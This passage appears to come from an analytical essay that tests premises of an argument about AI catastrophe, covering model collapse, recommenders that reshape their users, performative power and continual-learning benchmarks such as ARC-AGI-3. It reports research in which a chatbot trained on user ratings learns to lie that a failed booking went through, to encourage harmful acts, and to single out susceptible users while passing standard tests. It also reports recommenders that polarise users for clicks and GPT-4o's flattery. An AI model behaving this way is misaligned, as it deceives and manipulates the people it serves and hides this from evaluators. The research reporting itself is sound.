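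Many models on the web also learn from one another. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), whether a model collapses depends on where its data ultimately come from. A model that learns entirely from synthetic text can be safe if the model that wrote the text learned from stable sources. It collapses if a model without such sources influences it, directly or through other models. A company could therefore keep careful records of its own data and still inherit the problem from a supplier.

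### How much of the web do machines write?

Estimates of how much new web text is machine-written vary widely with the definition. In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, the marketing firm Graphite (2025) ran 65,000 English-language articles through an automatic detector and classed about half of the newest ones as mainly machine-written. In *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content*, Ahrefs (2025), which sells search-marketing tools, examined 900,000 new pages and classed only 2.5% as entirely machine-written and most of the rest as a mix of human and machine text.

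Both companies relied on detectors, which make mistakes, especially on text that a person has edited. They also counted pages on the open web, whereas developers filter web pages before training on them and may discard many of the low-quality articles in those counts. The figures still make it unlikely that nearly all new web text is written by humans, but they don't measure the synthetic share of any model's training data.

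### Choosing which synthetic data to keep

Developers also make synthetic data on purpose. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same test error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone.

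Textbook-style material that a model wrote from scratch did worse, and training on it alone produced notably higher error. Training data that was one-third this material eventually beat ordinary web text, but data that was two-thirds did not. This is probably because a rephrased page retains what its human author knew, while an invented textbook contains only what the model knew. Kang and colleagues tested a single round of training, so their results don't show whether the benefits would last through ten rounds.

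Developers can also check synthetic data before training on it. Suppose a model answers 70% of problems correctly, and a checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. About 92% of the accepted answers are then correct, so the next model learns from more accurate data than its predecessor produced. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found that even imperfect checkers could prevent collapse in two tasks, a matrix calculation and news summarisation.

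Filtering by human preference is riskier. People tend to publish the outputs they like, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows that repeated training on these selected outputs pushes a model towards whatever people prefer. Suppose an image model draws half its pictures in a popular style, and users always choose that style when one of two pictures has it. If each new model copies the chosen pictures, the popular style's share rises from 50% to 75%, then to 94%, and then to more than 99%. Users get the style they chose, but the model loses almost all its variety in three rounds. Mixing in real data counteracts this.

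### Frontier models and catastrophe

The most capable models of 2025 and 2026 show no obvious sign of collapse. The time horizons METR measured for new models rose steeply while machine-written text was spreading across the web. This is strong evidence against a general decline in quality, but much weaker evidence about rare cases, because METR's software tasks wouldn't detect that a model had become worse at a minor language. Developers also don't publish enough about their data to show whether progress would have been faster on a cleaner web. A direct test would be to train identical models on web text from 2021 and from 2026, filtered in the same way, and compare what they know about obscure subjects that have not changed.

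Even severe collapse would give little support to the argument that dangerous systems disable themselves. A trained model is a file of fixed numbers, which later changes to the web do not alter. If its successor were worse, the company could keep using the old model. An agent that searches the web would find more errors there, but it would keep its skills. Collapse could therefore delay more capable systems, which might allow more time for safety work, but it would not stop a system already capable of causing a catastrophe.

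Model collapse is more relevant to premise 4, that a system could not correct itself in time. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that the truth the models are learning never changes, so the original data stay correct. If a system transformed the world, its archived data would become outdated, and keeping them in the training set to prevent collapse would mean training on outdated information.

Hardt's 2026 analysis of retraining can be used to estimate how much training on earlier models' output slows a model's progress toward the truth. He leaves out sampling noise, so a model that learns only from its own output neither improves nor gets worse. If 10% of each round's training data are fresh and accurate, and the rest come from the latest model, the model's distance from the truth shrinks by 10% per round and falls below a tenth of its starting value after 22 rounds. Progress is far slower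 if developers instead keep all the data in one pool and train on the whole pool, with the same 10% fresh share in each addition. In the long run, halving the distance then takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed.

So the practice that protects a model against random loss also makes it slow to adapt when the world changes. Developers can avoid most of this delay by giving more weight to recent, reliable data, if they can identify it. This data doesn't have to be written by humans. For example, whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on how much of the web was written by machines.

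## Systems that gain from the changes they cause

A system can get better at predicting people by learning more about them, or by changing them so that they become easier to predict. Jiang and colleagues' simulated recommenders changed users in this way to some extent, as a side effect, since users with extreme interests click more predictably. If training rewards a system for causing such changes, premise 3 is doubtful. The system's surroundings would differ from its original training data, as the premise requires, but they would suit the system better.

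### Incentives that training hides or reveals

If some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others, a news site's recommender could raise its accuracy by driving the unpredictable readers away. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. They call it revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. It may not pursue even a revealed incentive, for instance because working out which articles repel which readers is too hard.

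Machine learning routinely relies on keeping some incentives hidden from the model. A model could raise its test score by memorising the test answers, so developers keep those answers out of its training. Similarly, a recommender that learns only from the latest click can't learn that its choices affect who visits next month. The incentive to influence who visits still exists, though, and a developer who changes the training method may reveal it to the recommender without changing its goal.

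### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments in which a learner that could detect the incentive would almost certainly pursue it.

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two numbers on every round. Both are drawn from bell curves centred on zero, and the learner's loss is its squared error, so predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected loss on the current round. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other will be exactly zero on the next round. If both curves have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per round. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number and zero for the other adds about 0.25 to its average loss on the first but has no loss on the other, for a total of about 1.25.

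Ordinary training almost never found this trick. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the current round's error, and the benefit arrives a round later.

Population-based training often did find it. This method trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At set intervals, it compares their scores, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to make its own environment easier scores well and gets copied, even though future results play no part in its own training.

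The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. These are the rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives the agent 0.5 more reward in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to its reward in the next round. An agent that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −0.5. The researchers told the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. An agent that cooperates fails the test because it is giving up current reward to increase future reward.

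Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always passed. With population-based training many failed, especially when the population was large and the interval between selections was short. Some failed even when selection happened after every round, even though a one-round score doesn't include later rewards. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that an agent's current policy is evidence about its previous move. A habitual cooperator probably cooperated last time too, so it scores 0, while a habitual defector scores −0.5. Selection on one round's reward can therefore favour agents whose past behaviour left them in good surroundings.

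Q-learning, which involves no population, sometimes failed for the same reason. Here the agent keeps a running average of the reward from each move and usually picks the move with the higher average. If it met all four situations equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But it tends to repeat its last move, so it mostly receives the −0.5 for repeated defection and the 0 for repeated cooperation. In three of the five runs in the paper's main text, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

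That result depended on how the agents started. In 30 runs, 10 agents ended up mostly cooperating, and all 10 started with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and a first round that followed cooperation. Agents without such a start always learned to defect. The Q-learning runs show that a short-sighted learner can behave as if it were investing in its surroundings, but they don't suggest that this is common.

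Krueger and colleagues then tried to hide the incentive again. Their method, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment on every round, so if a learner gives up reward to improve its surroundings, the next learner there gets the benefit. In both tests, this cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no agent ended up mostly cooperating.

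### The news-recommendation simulation

To study a more complicated setting than the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. In each round one reader arrives, and more loyal types are more likely to arrive. A small neural network chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on an article. The reader's type then becomes more loyal if it likes the top article's topic and less loyal if it does not. Its interest in that topic rises either way.

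Self-induced shift is therefore built into the environment, and any recommender placed in it would change its audience. The experiment could only test whether population-based training makes that change faster or larger.

Across 20 runs, accuracy rose sooner with population-based training, the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and those interests ended up further from where they began. After a few hundred rounds, the audience was usually a single type of reader.

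When the researchers compared learners at the same accuracy, population-based training produced more shift than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, and less below that. They infer that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. This is plausible, but the shift may also partly cause the higher accuracy, because an audience that has shrunk to one type is easier to predict. The pattern also depended on the settings, in particular on the mix of readers changing faster than the readers' interests.

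Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift here under population-based training, and it made learning harder without such training. In the small tests, every copy of the environment called for the same behaviour, but the news sites drifted apart as their audiences changed, so a recommender moved to another site might need to behave differently there.

### Planning ahead to change users

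Population-based training revealed the incentive by accident. Reinforcement learning over a long horizon also reveals it, because the method is designed to choose actions partly for their later effects. Large platforms have experimented with this method because it can increase engagement.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes are points on a circle. Users choose quite randomly at some points and consistently at others, and a recommender can earn more engagement when they choose consistently. The researchers compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that planned ahead. They also scored every choice by the tastes users had at the start, and by those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

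| Total score | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement, but what users chose had no value by their original standards. It had shifted their tastes to a part of the circle where they were easier to satisfy. Even the short-sighted recommender shifted them partway in the same direction. Including the two other scores in the training goal effectively penalized changing users' tastes. This largely prevented the shift but reduced the long-horizon engagement by about 30%.

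Carroll and colleagues also tested whether a system can anticipate such changes. They trained a model of users on past choices recorded under other recommenders, then trained a long-horizon recommender using only that model. When tested on the simulated users themselves, it scored 6.40, closing nearly 40% of the gap between the short-sighted recommender and the one trained directly on those users. So past data can prepare a system for at least some of the shift it will cause.

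The same experiment also provides some support for premise 3, because predictions learned from old data got worse after a large shift. The recommender that had learned directly from users changed them so much that the model estimated its engagement at 5.58, when the true figure was 7.49. The recommender kept its advantage anyway, because it had continued to learn from users as they changed.

All of this depends on users whose tastes change in ways that a recommender can exploit. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a set-up in which manipulation benefits the recommender, and they point out that this is not true of every real setting.

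### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) proposes a test for whether a recommender exploits its influence on users' preferences or merely has some. The test imagines a world in which recommendations never affect what users want. If the same training would have produced different recommendations in that world, the real system exploits what the paper calls user tampering. For user tampering to be learnable, it is enough that the system can influence users' preferences and would get more reward by doing so.

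Their simulation gives a recommender 30 chances to show a user a political article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Partisan users who see an article from the other side become more likely to click on articles from their own. This greatly simplifies a real finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The probability of a click in the simulation cannot exceed 75%.

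Another Q-learning program, which took later clicks into account, learned a three-phase strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their leanings, mostly by showing them left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. For the second half, it showed them mainly left-wing articles, which they now liked more. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on partisan users who were not included in its training. It showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, what they already liked.

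A recommender gains clicks by changing a user's behavior only if the session is long enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, but seeing eight right-wing articles would raise the 40% to 75%. Over 30 articles, showing only left-wing articles gets an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks, while showing the eight right-wing articles first gets 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3. Over ten articles, the averages are 4 clicks and 2.3. Starting with the right-wing articles gets more clicks only in sessions of at least 15 articles.

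The advantage was smaller in the actual simulation. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept converging on the manipulative strategy although a less manipulative one did about as well. But random recommendations include some articles from the other side, so the crude alternative may have earned part of its reward by accidentally polarising users.

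### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Language models can personalise their influence in ways that a list of articles cannot. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on the latest ratings after every round of conversations.

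Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot encouraged drug use and violence when users clearly wanted approval for them. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot claimed the booking had gone through, because users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, also became more harmful after this training.

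The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that these users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else proper advice. This chatbot scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, probably because nothing in the tests triggered the behaviour.

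Countermeasures helped in some cases and backfired in others. Mixing in safety data, even up to 75% of the training set, did little for the therapy chatbot, although it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. When a second model removed harmful conversations before training, the booking chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

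Many of these results are relevant to manipulation but are not examples of a system that gains from changing people. The therapy conversations lasted one turn, and the chatbot found and exploited a weakness that the susceptible users already had. Only one of the four tasks rewarded the chatbot for affecting what the user did next. In that task, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good short-term experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

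The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, expecting more manipulation, but found no significant increase compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to the training method, which became unstable in longer conversations. A more reliable method might well produce longer strategies, but their experiments don't show that it would.

### Were ChatGPT's users changed or only pleased?

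OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off.

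This is good evidence that ratings from real users can push a model towards pleasing them, but it doesn't show that the model changed anyone. People who approve of flattery may have liked it all along, which would produce the same ratings. To find out, OpenAI would have had to randomly assign people to a flattering or an ordinary version for some weeks, then give both groups the same ordinary chatbot and compare their opinions and ratings. If the group given the flattering version had come to reward flattery more, the model would have altered its own later feedback.

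Other evidence from real people covers parts of the mechanism. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions. Those people made mistakes, but nothing suggests that their preferences changed. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, the algorithm had a lasting effect on whom users followed. But the result doesn't establish that the new follows made these users easier to predict, or that the algorithm had learned to cause them for that reason.

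### Performative power

A system can gain by steering people only if it has some influence over them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure that influence. Let z(u) be the data that user u produces now, such as weekly hours spent on some type of video, and let z_f(u) be the data the same user would produce if the firm took action f. Performative power is

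P = the largest value, over all actions f available to the firm, of the average over users of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where dist measures how far apart the two outcomes are. Suppose a site has two viewers, who watch three and five hours of cookery videos a week. If the most influential change the site could make to its rankings would raise these figures to four and eight hours, the average change is two hours, so P = 2.

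The measure connects directly to the theory of performative prediction. The loss that a new model θ suffers after deployment splits into two parts:

PR(θ) = (loss of θ on current data) + (change in that loss caused by deploying θ)

A firm can reduce the first part by learning and the second by steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that the loss of a firm that only learns from current data exceeds the loss of one that also steers as well as possible by at most a constant times P. The constant depends on how sharply the loss responds to changes in the data. A firm with no performative power therefore gains nothing from steering. The biased coin in the discussion of retraining was a small example of successful steering, because the best model made outcomes less random.

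In their economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and the ability to treat each user differently increases it. Competition reduces it, and two firms that offer perfectly interchangeable services can have none. Real services are seldom interchangeable, so zero performative power is more a limiting case than a prediction.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2024 experiment in which a browser extension randomly rearranged the results of real web searches. Consistently moving the top result down could cut its traffic by as much as 66%. They use this figure to estimate Google's power over a rival price-comparison site. If 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and the average effect in those positions is 0.8 × 66%, then Google could influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's search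 traffic. The shares are partly assumed, and the experiment measured clicks, which can change without any change in what people want.

A system able to cause a catastrophe would presumably have a lot of performative power. This makes premise 1 more plausible, since such a system could greatly change its surroundings, but it also raises the limit on how much the system could gain from those changes. The theorem sets only an upper limit, and a powerful system may still lack the knowledge to steer the changes to its advantage.

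### When shift becomes a resource

The experiments suggest that a system can benefit from the shift it causes only if it has a long enough horizon, feedback on the effects of its actions, and enough capability. The required horizon depends on how soon the change brings a benefit. The political recommender needed a session long enough to recover the clicks it gave up, whereas the chatbot that encouraged smoking needed only two turns. Selection between learners can also replace planning, as in the prisoner's dilemma, if the learners stay in the surroundings they have made.

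A system must benefit from a change to learn to cause it. In the small tests, context swapping removed the connection between causing a change and benefiting from it. Developers could weaken that connection elsewhere, for instance by not training a chatbot on ratings from the people it talks to. Paid raters whom the model knows nothing about are harder to target individually, though Williams and colleagues expect models to find weaknesses that most raters share.

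The required capability varies a lot. A small chatbot could find a weakness its users already had. It is far harder for a system to work out how to reshape an economy or a government to its own advantage, and it might get little feedback before the attempt succeeded or failed. People would also resist once they noticed. The simulated users never resisted, and none of these experiments tested whether a system could steer its surroundings against opposition.

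So we can't treat self-induced shift in premise 3 as harm that simply comes from outside the system. Training tends to preserve the changes that raise a system's score, and a system that meets these conditions may become both more competent by its own measure and more dependent on its surroundings as they change. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, a recommender that has driven away nine types of reader will probably predict the tenth very well, but it would be poorly prepared if the others came back.

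## Whether a system can learn fast enough to keep up

A system that has shaped its surroundings to suit itself keeps that advantage only if it can adjust when they change again. Premise 4 of the argument about catastrophe is that it could not adjust in time. Whether that is true depends on how fast the surroundings change and how fast the system learns about the changes.

Suppose a delivery company's software estimates the average delivery time while the company's own vans slowly clog the roads. The true average rises by Δ hours with every delivery, and individual delivery times vary around it with a standard deviation of σ hours. The software uses the mean of the last w delivery times as its estimate.

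This estimate has two errors. Random variation moves it by about σ/√w, which shrinks as w grows. The deliveries in the mean also took place about w/2 deliveries ago on average, so the estimate lags behind the truth by about Δw/2, which increases with w. The sum of the two errors is smallest when

w = (σ/Δ)^(2/3)

and it then equals 1.5 × σ^(2/3) × Δ^(1/3). With σ = 1, three speeds of drift give these results:

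| Drift per delivery (hours) | Best w | Random error | Lag | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.008 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.125 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

When the drift is eight times as fast, the error only doubles, from 9 minutes to 18. This learner gets steadily worse as the drift speeds up, but it doesn't suddenly break down at any speed.

Premise 4 requires that as a system's influence grows, its surroundings change faster than it can learn, but they may not. If the company becomes ten times as large, its vans may clog the roads ten times as fast, but it also makes ten deliveries in the time it used to make one. The roads change by the same amount per delivery, so the error stays the same. This may partly explain why large recommenders keep working despite their own influence. But more influence doesn't provide more data about events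 that happen only once, such as a government's response to an attempted takeover.

If the change is steady, the software can improve on a mean by fitting a straight line through the last 1,000 deliveries and using the line's value at the latest one. The random error would be about 2σ/√w, or 4 minutes, with no lag as long as the drift stayed constant. If the city opened a new road, the line would keep rising for a while and the estimate would be too high.

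Sudden changes are harder to keep up with. If a bridge closes and every trip takes an hour longer, the mean time of the last 100 deliveries is still half an hour too low after 50 more deliveries. A dispatcher who heard about the closure on the radio would correct the estimate at once. How fast a system learns therefore depends on the kinds of information it can use as well as the number of observations it gets.

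### Learners that allow for their own influence

When a system causes the shift itself, it can try to work out the effect of its actions. In the example where retraining ran away, a forecast of θ led to average sales of 1 + 1.2θ. Sales can't be negative, so θ will now stand for a popular newsletter's forecast of the percentage change in a share price, and readers trade on that forecast.

Suppose there is no noise. The newsletter forecasts 0 and the price rises by 1%. It then forecasts 1 and the price rises by 2.2%. Each point of forecast seems to add 1.2 points to the outcome, so a correct forecast has to satisfy θ = 1 + 1.2θ, which gives θ = −5. If the newsletter now forecasts −5, the price will fall by 5%. Two observations are therefore enough to find the correct forecast, whereas ordinary retraining moved the newsletter's forecasts further from it.

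The weakness is that the newsletter has tried only forecasts of 0 and 1, so it has to extend the line to a forecast five points lower than any it has tried. Readers who buy on good news may not sell as much on bad news, since many own no shares. If each point of forecast fall lowers the price by only half a point, a forecast of −5% produces an actual change of 1 − 2.5 = −1.5%, and the forecast misses by 3.5 points.

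Noise makes this worse. If random variation leads the newsletter to estimate the slope as 1.1 instead of 1.2, it will forecast −10 and the price will fall by 11%. The newsletter can then estimate the slope much more precisely, because its trials are 11 points apart instead of one, but it gets this information only by causing the 11% fall. A system may be unable to learn the effect of a very large action from small ones, and some large actions can't be undone.

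The slope may also change, because readers who lose money on the newsletter's advice will stop following it. The newsletter then has to track the slope, just as the delivery company tracks its average.

### How deployed systems adapt

The quickest way for a language model to adapt is to use its context, the text it can process at one time. Someone can paste in a new tax rule, and the model can apply it seconds later. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that this meets the mathematical definition of learning, although the model relies on its prior knowledge and any examples in the prompt rather than explicitly encoding what it observes. The model loses everything it picked up in a conversation when the conversation ends, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to amnesia.

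Longer contexts would postpone the loss. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that context length is growing 30-fold per year and suggests very long contexts as one way for models to learn on the job. It warns that processing them could be prohibitively slow or expensive without much better hardware and algorithms.

Search and other tools also help, because a model that can look up today's prices or run a program doesn't have to remember the prices or the program's output. But search can only reveal a change that somebody has already noticed and written about. A system whose own actions are causing the change may be the first to encounter it.

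An agent can also keep notes between sessions. *When Memories Get Good* argues that notes, combined with summaries of older text, could become quite a useful substitute for continual learning during 2026 and 2027. It also describes a common failure in which a model brings up stored notes where they don't belong. Kimi K2.5 kept mentioning a note about an apple in conversations where it wasn't relevant, while Claude ignored the note. In a changing world, an agent also needs to identify which of its notes are out of date.

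In fine-tuning, the developer collects new examples and uses them to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. The new skill lasts and every copy of the model can have it, but the developer needs suitable examples and time to test the result. Conditions keep changing during that delay. If the delivery company updates its software only once every 1,000 deliveries, its estimate falls up to another hour behind before each update, even at the slowest drift in the table.

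Training a model's weights on new material can also damage its old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This is a large part of why developers of leading models have not widely adopted continual learning in the strict sense, where the weights keep changing after deployment. Chan presented tests of a possible remedy in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. A model that can tell from its context which task it is doing might make more targeted changes to its weights.

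Continual learning would also create a problem for safety testing. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a programming assistant whose weights change whenever users accept or reject its suggestions, so that after six months it is no longer the model the company evaluated.

Finally, a system can learn a model of its surroundings and use it to plan, testing actions in the model before taking them in the world. The system then needs fewer real trials, which helps when they are slow or dangerous. *Schema* (2026) applies this idea to unfamiliar computer games by having agents write what they discover about a game as a program. However, errors in the model can lead to bad plans, and these errors tend to be largest where the system has no experience, as in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues.

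### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

The most direct published evidence on how quickly current systems learn comes from 135 small games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols. Each game has several levels, and later ones require players to combine what they learned earlier.

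The score measures how much experience a player needs. For each completed level, it is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. An AI system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4% and has to stop there. Later levels count for more.

To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people completed each one. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

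When the benchmark came out in March 2026, leading models could hardly play. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives a best score of 0.37%, measured against the second-best human player. After the foundation adopted the easier median baseline in April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%.

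These scores come from games that the foundation does not publish, and from a standard harness, the software that connects a model to a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra scored 99.9% on the same games with a second harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The second harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises old material when the conversation gets too long. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result without them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness.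 That comparison combines the effects of a better model and better memory.

Memory alone makes a big difference. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model retained its reasoning and summarised old material. In the original set-up, it couldn't access its earlier thinking, so it had to work out the game again before every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general-purpose settings available to all customers were fair, though he acknowledged that they make it harder to compare companies.

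The 62.7% figure is the right one for tracking progress since March, but the higher figure may be more relevant to premise 4, because a company that deploys an agent will normally let it keep its earlier reasoning. With the second harness and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this respect.

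Astra did this largely by building models of the games. It wrote down objects, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own. In a separate test where it could also run code, it began a maze game by writing a program to find routes. It then added programs for combat and for moving guards, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. This is planning with a learned model, and the last program directly checks whether the model still matches the game.

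### What the games leave out

There are good reasons not to apply these results directly to a world in upheaval. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and one observation can be enough to learn a rule. Also, nothing happens until the player moves, and the score doesn't count thinking time, so a system that needs few trials does very well even if it thinks slowly. An economy in crisis would keep changing while the system was thinking.

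The improvement since March may also be due to practice as much as to faster learning. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, although there is no evidence that it trained on the actual ones. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

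A player that knows the rules before its first move has recognised them from something it has seen before. That recognition still helps in a changed world if the new conditions resemble something in training, but it would not help much with unprecedented conditions, which are the ones premise 4 depends on.

Adaptations that people build for a system can be even narrower. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that a team at Duke University developed using three of the games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game in the wider public set, but with it the model still scored 0% on another.

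### The dispute over continual learning

People who expect AI to soon change the economy disagree about how much AI's lack of lasting learning matters. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a huge bottleneck. In a summary quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he says it is hard to get ordinary human-like work out of language models because they lack some basic abilities. He thinks this, rather than old-fashioned management, is why large companies have been slow to adopt them.

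Patel added another argument in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were spending heavily on training models in one skill after another. He argued that this would be pointless if they were close to building a system that could learn on the job like a person, because the system could pick up those skills by itself.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that the gap was fundamental. He told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The amounts of training data seem to support him, though the comparison is rough. By common estimates, a teenager has heard or read at most a few hundred million words, while developers train large language models on trillions. These figures leave out everything the teenager has seen and touched, as well as whatever evolution contributed, and the model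 learns about far more subjects than any teenager does.

Premise 4 depends less on how much data a model needed in its original training than on how much more it needs when something changes. ARC-AGI-3 measures the latter, and there Astra was more efficient than the typical tester who finished a level, at least in simple games with good memory tools. Sutskever's remark is therefore a poor guide to how 2026 models cope with that kind of novelty, but it could still be true of messier work.

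Leading figures at Anthropic took the opposite view of continual learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. Amodei has since doubted that continual learning is necessary and suggested that doing without it might be one way to keep AI systems safe.

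Part of the disagreement is about what counts as learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers now mostly treat continual learning as a problem of managing context. Systems improved a lot in 2026 if good notes and summaries count as learning, as the ARC-AGI-3 results illustrate. Douglas's prediction looks much less successful so far if the weights have to change during use.

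People can also do some of a system's learning for it. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* replies to Patel that once its author has worked out how to get an AI to do something, he does not have to work it out again. A company can then give the same instructions to every copy. This works well when tasks stay the same, but badly if they keep changing or if the system is acting against the wishes of the people who would have to teach it.

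Benchmarks rarely separate a system's initial ability from its improvement over time. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes Continual Learning Bench, which makes this separation and then checks whether the improvement survives a change in the environment. This test is more relevant to premise 4 than a single overall score, because a highly capable system may still have trouble replacing what it has learned.

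### Opponents who adapt

Unlike the traffic that a company estimates, people who oppose an AI system would look for the situations it handles worst and create them. The best-documented example is from the board game Go, where even a very strong program can fail when opponents do this.

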